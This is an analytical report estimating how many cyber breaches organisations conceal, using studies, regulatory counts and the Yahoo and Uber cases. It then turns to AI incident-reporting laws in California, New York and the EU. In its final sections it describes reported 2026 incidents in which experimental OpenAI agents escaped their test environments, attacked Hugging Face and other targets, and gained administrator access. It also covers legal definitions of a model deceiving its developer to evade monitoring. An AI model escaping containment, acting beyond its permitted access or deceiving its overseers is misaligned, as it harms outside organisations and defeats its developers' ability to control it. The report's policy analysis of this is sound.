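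At a press conference in January 2023, FBI director Christopher Wray said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement during those months, according to Rev's *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript* (2023). If so, police records based on reports alone would have missed about 80% of the victims. Few of those victims could have failed to report because they hadn't noticed the attack, since a ransomware gang has to make itself known to its victims to collect the money.

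The 20% is the share of victims who told the police, and it does not measure how many told the public. Some of the other 80% may have notified customers, a regulator or an insurer. Many victims were outside the United States, and Wray did not say whether the figure includes reports to foreign police. The FBI's help may also have reduced reporting. The FBI warned one university before Hive had deployed its ransomware, so the university had no need to call the police.

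Most of Hive's victims were schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations in the United States, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), so they were also not typical companies. Hospitals must by law report breaches of patient data, but not necessarily to the police. CBS News' *FBI office in San Francisco warns of increase in cyber crimes* reports that the FBI has seen the same pattern across several operations. That makes it less likely that the 20% was specific to Hive, although the report gives no figures for the other operations.

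### Attacks that companies withheld from investors

An incident that a company tried to keep quiet may still become public if customers or the hackers reveal it. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) used such cases to test whether companies hide their worst attacks. The sample contained 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. Most of the attacks came after the SEC staff issued its guidance in October 2011.

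They sorted the attacks into three groups. Companies disclosed 143 attacks before outsiders discovered them, or at the same time. Companies withheld another 47, which they had known about for at least two days before an outsider revealed them. Outsiders also discovered the other 86, but the company then either said the attack was immaterial or did not respond. The table shows the average severity of each group on a ten-point index, based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. It also shows the average change in share price relative to the market.

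| | Disclosed by company | Withheld | Called immaterial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 143 | 47 | 86 |
| Average severity | 4.32 | 4.92 | 3.08 |
| Share price after 3 trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% | +0.27% |
| Share price after 30 trading days | −0.72% | −3.56% | +0.95% |

Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month after news of a withheld attack, compared with 0.7% after the company disclosed one itself. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies withhold their more severe attacks and disclose the milder ones. The companies' own damage estimates are consistent with this, averaging 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, but they exist for only 13 withheld and 19 disclosed attacks, and the difference is not statistically significant. The difference in the severity index is only weakly significant.

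Investors may also have reacted to the concealment itself, perhaps because they wondered what else the managers were hiding or expected lawsuits. Among the 38 attacks with a damage estimate, share prices fell 2.8 percentage points more over the month for withheld attacks than for immaterial ones, after adjusting for the damage, though this difference could be due to chance.

Amir and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by using the state in which a company is incorporated, assuming that companies from states with strict notification laws would withhold less. Their results are hard to believe: withholding an attack appears to raise the share price by 20 percentage points over three days but lower it by 12 over 30 days. The method probably can't isolate the effect of concealment, because state notification laws depend on where the affected customers live, not where the company is incorporated.

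A more serious problem is how the researchers chose the groups. Outsiders also revealed the 86 "immaterial" attacks, but the researchers put these in a separate group, usually on the basis of the company's own statement. This removes mild attacks from the withheld group but not from the disclosed group. If we add the 86 to the 47, the average severity of attacks revealed by outsiders is about 3.7, lower than the 4.3 for disclosed attacks. The average fall in share price over a month is about 0.6%, almost the same as the 0.7% for disclosed attacks.

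Separating them is reasonable because companies had no duty to tell investors about immaterial attacks, and some may not have known about an attack before outsiders did. But the finding that companies hide their worst attacks depends on this choice. The 47 also include only withheld attacks that somebody discovered. An attack that affects millions of customers is more likely to come out than one that affects a few hundred, so the attacks that remain secret could be much milder on average.

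Executives with more to lose from a falling share price seem to have been more willing to hide serious attacks, which gives the conclusion more support. Excluding immaterial attacks, companies whose top executives held large amounts of stock and options withheld 33% of their attacks, compared with 23% at other companies. The attacks withheld by the first group were also more severe than those it disclosed, while at the other companies withheld and disclosed attacks were almost equally severe.

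*Insider Trading and Disclosure*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of a later study by the same researchers, covers 192 attacks, 33 of which companies withheld. Top officers sold unusually large amounts of stock before outsiders revealed a withheld attack. Other insiders did not, and there was no significant insider selling before companies disclosed attacks themselves. The officers presumably expected the news to hurt the share price, which suggests that they kept quiet for some reason other than thinking the attack was trivial.

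The US state comparisons suggest the opposite. States that published breach letters listed smaller breaches, which suggests that small breaches were the ones that otherwise stayed hidden. Both findings can be true if a breach's severity for investors differs from the number of people it affects. A breach of a million customers' records is hard to hide because so many people can notice it, while the theft of a company's designs may cost far more without anyone outside finding out. There is fairly good evidence that some managers deliberately withheld news of attacks they thought would be costly, but it does not show that hidden attacks are generally worse than disclosed ones.

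Outsiders were the first to reveal 133 of the 276 known attacks, or 48%, so the public record of those attacks did not depend on the companies coming forward. This is not the share of attacks that companies conceal, because it leaves out every attack that no one ever revealed and includes some that companies had not yet discovered.

### What the 40% estimate measures

Amir and colleagues also estimated that investors must already see a 40% chance of an attack before a manager chooses to disclose it. This figure is easy to mistake for the share of attacks that companies withhold.

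The estimate comes from a model that the economist Ronald Dye published in 1985. In the model, a manager knows about an attack and how much it will reduce the share price, but investors do not know whether an attack has happened. If the company says nothing, investors lower the price a little to allow for the chance that it is hiding one. This reduction equals the probability that the manager is withholding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from withheld attacks. The manager discloses the attack only when the actual loss is smaller than this reduction.

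At the threshold, disclosure and silence cost the same:

threshold loss = probability of withholding × average loss from withheld attacks

The probability therefore equals the threshold loss divided by the average withheld loss. For the withheld loss, Amir and colleagues used the 3.56% fall in the month after outsiders revealed an attack. They could not observe the threshold, so they assumed that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the threshold. The threshold is then twice the average disclosed loss of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44% by 3.56% gives a probability of 40%.

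The estimate depends heavily on the inputs. It is 45% using share prices over three days and 69% using the companies' own damage estimates. Without the assumption of an even spread, the method gives only a lower bound, 20%. The average fall of 0.72% after disclosed attacks is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the numerator is very uncertain.

For the most severe attacks, Amir and colleagues report a probability of 99.7%, but they seem to have counted the effect of disclosure twice in the loss from withheld attacks. Their regression compares disclosed and withheld attacks separately with immaterial ones, so there is no reason to add the two effects together. Without that addition, the same formula gives about 117%, which is impossible for a probability.

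There is also little sign that investors suspected an attack. Share prices rose by an average of 1% relative to the market between ten days and two days before the news came out, when one would expect them to fall if investors had thought there was a 40% chance of an attack. Amir and colleagues cite this rise to show that the market had not reacted early, but it makes the 40% figure harder to believe.

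Neither the 40% nor the remaining 60% can therefore be used as the share of attacks that companies conceal. Even if the model were right, estimating that share would also require knowing how many attacks occur and how often investors' suspicion reaches the threshold. The finding about incentives is more useful. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that disclosure almost automatically brings lawsuits, and that this is probably the true reason companies stay silent even when they say an attack was immaterial. The prospect of lawsuits gives a company a strong reason to say nothing if it expects nobody to find out.

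### Yahoo and Uber

Government investigations of two concealed breaches revealed what happened inside the companies, which statistics rarely show. According to the SEC's 2018 order, Yahoo's security team learned in December 2014 that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, including birth dates, encrypted passwords and answers to security questions. The team told senior managers and lawyers, but for almost two years Yahoo told investors in its filings only that a breach might happen. Yahoo announced the theft in September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon, and said it affected at least 500 million accounts.

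Verizon cut its purchase price by $350 million. In April 2018, Altaba, the company that remained after the sale, paid a $35 million penalty to settle the SEC's charges. The case was the SEC's first against a company for failing to disclose a cyber breach.

Yahoo had also suffered a larger breach in 2013, which turned out to have affected all 3 billion of its accounts. The company said it had not known about this breach until police showed it stolen data in late 2016. In the iceberg model, the 2014 breach was at Level 3 (known only to the organisation) and the 2013 breach was at Level 4 (unknown even to the organisation). A stricter disclosure law might have exposed the 2014 breach sooner, but it would not have exposed the 2013 breach until someone found it.

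In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 US driver's licence numbers. To hide the breach, Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements falsely stating that they had not taken any data. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the agency ten days before he learned of the new one.

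Uber disclosed the breach a year later, after a new chief executive took over and ordered an investigation. In 2018, it agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

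Uber hid its breach even though California's mandatory notification law already covered driver's licence numbers. Its internal records described the payment as a reward for finding a flaw, so anyone counting breaches from those records would have missed this one. Yahoo disclosed its breach only during a sale, and Uber only under a new chief executive. The two cases show that senior staff can know of a breach and the company can still keep it secret for a year or more. Because both concealments eventually failed, they cannot show how often others succeed.

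## How much voluntary reporting conceals

When reporting is voluntary, organisations probably tell the regulator about only one in five of the reportable breaches they detect, with a plausible range of one in ten to one in two. This estimate rests mainly on Australia and Canada, where the same regulators counted reports before and after reporting became compulsory. Comparisons from the United States give concealed shares from 38% to 97%, but they measure different things.

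| Comparison | Looser count | Stricter or fuller count | Multiplier | Concealed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, all reports | 159 voluntary reports in a year | 1,132 reports in the first full compulsory year | 7.1 | 86% |
| Australia, mandatory reports only | The same 159 | 964 mandatory reports | 6.1 | 84% |
| Canada | About 113 voluntary reports in a year | 680 reports in the first compulsory year | 6.0 | 83% |
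| US state laws | 781 breaches listed for 2015 | 1,264 predicted if every state had stricter rules | 1.6 | 38% |
| SEC rule | 30 incidents in part of 2023 | 48 companies in the same months under the rule | 1.6 | 38% |
| Insurance claims | Incidents in public databases | Incidents estimated from claims | About 33 | 97% |

For Australia, the count of 964 is the better guide to what organisations had been hiding, because it includes only breaches the law required them to report. Some of the 159 earlier reports probably concerned less serious breaches, and excluding those too would raise the multiplier above 6.1. Reading the regulator's 712% as an increase would wrongly give a multiplier of 8.12 and a concealed share of 88%.

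The Canadian baseline of 113 comes from the regulator's sixfold ratio. Abubakar Khan, an official at the regulator, told Canadian Underwriter that voluntary reports had levelled off at around 100 a year. A baseline of 100 would give a multiplier of 6.8 and a concealed share of 85%.

The two figures of 38% agree only by coincidence. Both multipliers estimate how much a stricter rule adds to a system where some reporting was already mandatory. The figure of 1,264 is a model's prediction, and the SEC counts are so small that the concealed share could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

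The insurance figure covers everything missing from public sources, including attacks that the victim did report to a regulator.

### When a multiplier measures concealment

The number of reports a regulator receives depends on several quantities that it cannot observe separately:

reports = incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported + unnecessary reports

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) uses tuberculosis in Brazil to explain why unreported cases are hard to estimate. A region might record 50 cases because it has 100 and reports half of them, or because it has 500 and reports a tenth. Collecting more counts of the same kind doesn't show which is true. Researchers need either some counts known to be complete or an outside estimate of the reporting rate. Stoner and colleagues used an outside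 estimate because no complete counts existed for small regions.

A change in the law offers a partial way around this problem. If the number of incidents is the same before and after, it cancels out when one count is divided by the other. The full relationship, where each change is the later value divided by the earlier one, is:

multiplier = change in incidents × change in detection × change in reporting × inflation from unnecessary reports

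The multiplier measures the change in reporting only if all the other terms equal one and the reporting threshold stays the same.

The estimate of concealment is too high if, after the new law takes effect, attacks increase, detection improves, the reporting threshold falls or organisations file unnecessary reports. It is too low if the count from before the law includes reports that another law prompted, as Canada's did, or reports below the new threshold, as Australia's probably did. It is also too low if the new law reduces the number of breaches.

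Breaking the law also makes the estimate too low. The multiplier compares voluntary reports with compulsory ones, but some organisations stay silent even when they have a duty to report. The share of all detected, reportable breaches that a voluntary system misses is:

hidden share = 1 − compliance rate ÷ multiplier

With a multiplier of 4 and perfect compliance, the hidden share is 75%. If organisations report only 80% of the breaches they should, the hidden share rises to 80%.

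Nobody knows the compliance rate in Australia or Canada, but compulsory systems elsewhere are clearly imperfect. In Brazil, doctors must report tuberculosis, but the World Health Organization estimated that the system detected only 84% to 91% of cases between 2012 and 2014. The Scottish Government received 20 incident reports in 2024 under Britain's rules for essential services, and Ali and Hicks found that 11 of them missed the 72-hour deadline. These delays suggest that many operators did not treat the duty as urgent.

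### Correcting the Australian and Canadian figures

Suppose breaches in Australia rose by 20% between the two years, and a third of the 1,132 later reports concerned events that nobody would previously have counted as breaches. Removing that third leaves 755 reports. Dividing by 1.2 to allow for the growth in breaches leaves 629, or 4.0 times the earlier 159. The estimated concealed share would then fall from 86% to 75%.

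A 20% rise in breaches in a single year is probably too high. Avanzi and colleagues found that the number of breaches in eight US states was fairly stable until 2020. Australia's mandatory reports had not grown by 25% until 2025, and that total includes an 8% rise in the final year, according to the Australian regulator's release *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*. Before the law, voluntary reports had grown faster, by about 40% since 2016–17. If breaches also grew by 40%, the multiplier would be 3.4 and the concealed share about 70%.

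The assumption that a third of the reports were unnecessary comes from Britain. In the first months of the GDPR, the UK regulator's breach line received about 500 calls a week. Roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to staff, that their breach did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to a speech reproduced in Wired-Gov's *CBI Cyber Security*. Pinsent Masons' *ICO warns over reporting data breaches* quotes the regulator as saying that some organisations over-report "because they want to manage their perceived risk" and others because they think they have to report everything.

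A third is probably too high for Australia. The British callers were asking for advice, and many presumably never filed a report. The Australian regulator classed only 168 of the 1,132 reports it received, or 15%, as not legally required. The correction also removes minor events from the later year but not from the earlier one. If a third of the 159 voluntary reports were equally minor, the two adjustments would cancel out, and the multiplier would be 5.9 after the allowance for growth.

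The correction nearly halves the multiplier but lowers the concealed share by only 11 percentage points. Any large multiplier implies a high concealed share, so even quite big errors in the counts do not change the conclusion that most breaches went unreported. But estimating the true number of breaches from a voluntary count requires the multiplier, so 100 voluntary reports could represent about 700 breaches or about 400.

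Australia's concealed share would fall below 50% only if about two-thirds of the 1,132 reports were unnecessary, assuming the same 20% growth in breaches. The regulator's own classification makes that unlikely. It is still possible, because in Alberta 60% of the reports in the first compulsory year either did not meet the legal test or were not covered by the law.

Canada's figure is more open to challenge. Removing the reports that probably fell below the threshold reduces the multiplier to 3.5, or to 2.4 using Alberta's first-year rate. If breaches also grew by 20%, the multipliers fall to 2.9 and 2.0, which imply concealed shares of 66% and 50%. Both shares are probably too low, because the calculation counts every voluntary report as serious.

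### Estimates from police records

Crime victims can generally choose whether to tell the police, so police records also indicate how much organisations report voluntarily. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on Dutch companies between 2019 and 2022. It combined police records with the cases of a company that helps victims recover and with leak sites, where gangs publish data stolen from victims who refuse to pay. It used the overlap between these lists to estimate how many attacks appeared on none of them.

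The overlap can mislead if being on one list changes an attack's chance of being on another. The police knew of ten of the 11 attacks on large companies that the recovery firm handled. If they knew of the same proportion of all attacks on large companies, the total would be about 53, but the lists already contain 57. Victims who hire professional help are evidently more likely to go to the police, perhaps because the firm encourages them to. Meurs and colleagues used a model that allows for this connection.

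They estimated that large and medium companies suffered 356 attacks, of which 145 appeared on at least one list. In their abstract, they say that victims reported this share, about 41%, to the police. But the police knew of only 123, or 35% of the estimated total.

The total of 356 looks too high, however. Among companies of the same size that did not use the recovery firm, the model assumes that the police are equally likely to know about an attack whether or not it appears on a leak site. In this group, the police knew of 20 of the 35 attacks on large and medium companies that leak sites listed, or 57%. They also knew of 78 attacks that were not on leak sites. If those were 57% of all such attacks, about 58 more would appear on none of the lists, but the paper estimates 211.

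The published counts also do not quite match the paper's totals for each source, so the researchers may have fitted their model to slightly different data. If 58 attacks were missing, the police would have known of about 60% of the total. Survey results from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, fall between the two estimates. Among companies that suffered a ransomware attack in 2021 and 2022, 48% of large ones and 43% of medium ones went to the police.

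These figures imply that the police did not hear about 40% to 65% of ransomware attacks on larger Dutch companies, well below the concealed shares for Australia and Canada. Reporting should be unusually common for ransomware, because an attack can stop a company from working and the company's insurer may insist on a police report. Smaller victims report much less often. Meurs and colleagues cite reporting rates of 2.8% to 5.1% for Deadbolt, ransomware that mostly hit individuals and small businesses.

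Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2026) give a much higher estimate in *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*, a preliminary study of two Swiss cantons. They treat the chance that a crime enters police records as the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it comes to light. To separate the two, they look for factors that affect one but not the other. For example, a factor might make companies more likely to report attacks without making attacks more common. If that factor strongly increases recorded crime, many crimes must previously have gone unrecorded.

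The police recorded cybercrimes against 0.03% of companies a month in St Gallen and 0.01% in Zug. Bellert and colleagues estimate the true rates at 9.8% to 17.9% and 2.4% to 10.8%, which would mean that more than 99% of cybercrimes go unrecorded. The result depends on whether the chosen factors affect only one of the two probabilities. The St Gallen estimate would also mean that an average company suffers more than one cybercrime a year. That may be right if the estimate includes attacks that did little damage or that the company never noticed, but then the 99% does not measure how many serious, known breaches companies keep quiet.

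### Undetected breaches and hidden harm

The multiplier leaves out breaches that organisations never detect. If they detect 60% of breaches and voluntarily report 20% of those, the regulator hears about only 12% of all breaches.

Bellert and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that organisations take an average of 207 days to detect an attack. They also cite a survey by Keeper Security, a password-management company, in which 41% of participants said that incidents had not been reported even inside their organisation. An attack that an employee notices but never mentions to a manager is hard to classify, because somebody knew about it but the people responsible for reporting it did not.

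The types of attack that organisations report also suggest that many others go undetected. All five cyberattacks that met the legal threshold for health services in England in 2024 were ransomware, which victims can hardly miss. But the following year, ransomware made up only about 10% of the incidents that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre rated significant or highly significant, according to a chart that Ali and Hicks cite. The comparison is rough because the centre covers many other sectors and the health rules apply only to incidents that cause disruption.

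The share of breaches that stay hidden can also differ greatly from the share of harm that stays hidden. Suppose one breach exposes 100,000 people and four others expose 500 each. If only the large one becomes known, 80% of the breaches stay hidden but only about 2% of the victims do. If only one of the small ones becomes known, 80% of the breaches still stay hidden, but so do more than 99% of the victims.

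Reported breaches are just as uneven in size. The 680 Canadian reports covered well over 28 million affected people, an average of more than 41,000 per report, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. But many of the breaches affected only one person, and a few huge ones, including those at the bank Capital One and the financial group Desjardins, account for much of the total. In Australia, 83% of the breaches, or about 800, affected fewer than 1,000 people each. Together they must have affected fewer than 800,000 people, so a single breach affecting a million people would exceed their combined total.

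Large breaches of personal data are harder to hide, so hidden breaches probably account for a smaller share of victims than of incidents. Bisogni and colleagues provide some support for this. Their model predicts 1,264 public breaches if no state had a risk-of-harm exemption and 1,005 if every state had one, and they describe the 1,005 as more severe. But their estimate of the exemption's effect is fragile, and the number of victims leaves out some harms, such as the commercial damage that some managers tried to keep from investors.

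### A range for detected breaches

The estimate that 80% of detected, reportable breaches go unreported under voluntary reporting uses the corrected Australian multiplier of 4 and assumes 80% compliance with the law. The low end of the range, 50%, uses the harshest correction for Canada, a multiplier of 2, and assumes full compliance. The high end, 90%, uses a multiplier of 6, close to the uncorrected figures for both countries, and assumes 60% compliance. For each breach they report voluntarily, organisations would therefore leave one to nine others they know of unreported, with four as the best guess.

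More than half of such breaches probably went unreported in Australia and Canada. Both countries' counts jumped within a year, and the share could be lower only if several unfavourable assumptions were all true. The 80% figure is much less certain because it depends on a compliance rate that nobody has measured. The two countries have similar privacy laws, and their reports cover many small organisations. Larger companies may report more, as the Dutch ransomware figures suggest.

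Canada's regulator could measure the hidden share more directly by inspecting the breach records of a random sample of businesses. It could count how many recorded breaches met the threshold and how many of those the business had reported. This would replace the assumed compliance rate with a measured one, at least for recorded breaches.

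## What AI developers must report and what they have disclosed

Breach notification laws cover AI companies that hold personal data, but they rarely apply when a model escapes from a test environment or deceives the people testing it. California, New York and the European Union have therefore given AI developers separate reporting duties. Most of these duties begin only after serious harm, and no authority appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. Outsiders know about incidents inside AI developers in 2026 mainly from company announcements, journalists, victims and a lawsuit.

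### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims.

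A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
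- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user (Mayer Brown, 2025).

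Three of the four definitions require actual harm. The fourth can cover a near miss, but only if the developer concludes that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A model that escapes from its test environment and breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone may not meet any of the four.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

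The report can be brief. It includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the statutory text on CounselStack. Members of the public can also file reports, so an outside victim does not have to rely on the developer to report an incident.

The public cannot read these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the state Attorney General can share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties against a large developer that fails to report, of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must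 also report but face no such penalty.

SB 53 also gives the state some information about risks before any harm occurs. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. But these assessments need not list what has already gone wrong.

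In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have violated SB 53's publication duties when it released its latest models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said the company had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### Proposals to widen the definition

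In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California used *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to ask a state agency to consider expanding the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", so that it would cover those that large developers had recently reported. His request suggests that the existing definition did not clearly cover them.

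The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. They would expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, and the narrower 2025 definition still applies.

### New York's RAISE Act

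New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, 2026).

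Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, they will contain the same four pieces of information as reports in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state can enforce the act, but private individuals cannot sue under it.

The amendments seem to have removed many near misses from the act. The earlier version covered the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, according to the National Law Review. Such an event had to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it didn't have to have hurt anyone. The final version largely follows California's definitions, under which a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

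Hochul sought changes on the grounds that the bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A vague definition can produce many unnecessary reports. But under the narrower definition, New York's regulator will probably not learn of many incidents that would give early warning of a serious failure.

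Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states' laws by the think tank AEI.

### Federal pre-emption

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply unless a court blocks the laws or Congress overrides them. Congress had not done so by mid-November 2026, when California was still planning to extend SB 53.

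States could also accept a federal reporting scheme in place of their own. New York's new office will be able to approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and California's SB 53 has a similar provision. Developers could then report once to a federal agency instead of separately to each state.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

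The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm than the state laws do. Article 55 applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These companies must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

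A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act sets no fixed deadline for these reports, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) does. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

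Of these duties, the five-day rule best fits what happened at OpenAI in 2026. It explicitly covers cyberattacks and cases where a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, and it applies even without an injury. But the Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so it is unclear how far the duty extends to an experimental model that no customer has used.

The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, but it left the reporting duty for general-purpose models in place.

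| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| What developers report | Four kinds of critical safety incident, three requiring actual harm | Largely the same as California | Serious incidents, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay, or two to 15 days under the code |
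| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Publication | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Individual reports not public | No duty to publish reports |

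### Official counts

There appears to be no public count of the reports that California or the European Commission has received. New York cannot have one yet, because its law is not in force.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. The report will cover incidents the office has reviewed, so the total could differ from the number of reports it received. The Attorney General must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by the same date, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

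A very low first count would be hard to interpret, for much the same reasons that the small number of filings under the SEC's rule is hard to interpret. The figures will combine all developers, so readers may also be unable to tell whether one company sent most of the reports or which companies sent none.

### The Hugging Face attack

The most detailed public account of an incident inside an AI developer comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was supposed to keep inside its research environment.

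According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If OpenAI's account is right, the attack was initially at Level 4 of the iceberg, unknown even to the organisation responsible, so a duty to report could not have revealed it sooner.

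The complaint says similar attacks were discovered after the one on Hugging Face. The targets were code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Newsom's executive order refers to agents that had worked to hack other companies, in some cases "undetected for months".

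On 18 August, OpenAI publicly cited the Hugging Face attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which also gave early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training.

But OpenAI did not reveal how many such incidents had occurred. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". In response to subpoenas, OpenAI allegedly supplied public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders about selected incidents.

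These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and Johnson had not received a response from OpenAI when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) was published. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control. It could include brief escapes that did no damage, and one attack by hundreds of agents might count once or many times. The messages to outsiders suggest OpenAI had told some affected organisations about incidents that the public had not heard of.

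The opening page of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. This does not show whether OpenAI broke SB 53, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on a violation of another law. The public cannot find out from the state whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, because those reports are confidential. Even if OpenAI did report the attack, a short statement of what happened would not have given the Attorney General the detail he now wants.

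### OpenAI's voluntary reports

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for disclosing misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers intend. Alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. It also started a new process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

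The six reports show that OpenAI will disclose some problems the law probably does not require it to report. But the company chooses what to publish, so readers cannot tell what share of its known incidents the six represent. Comparing the reports with the 80 losses of control would be misleading, because a misalignment report may describe a pattern of behaviour rather than one event, and the behaviour need not involve an escape.

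Four days after OpenAI published the framework, another research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). That article appeared on 26 September, so the public knew within six days. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's own incident report linked this escape to a pause in training.

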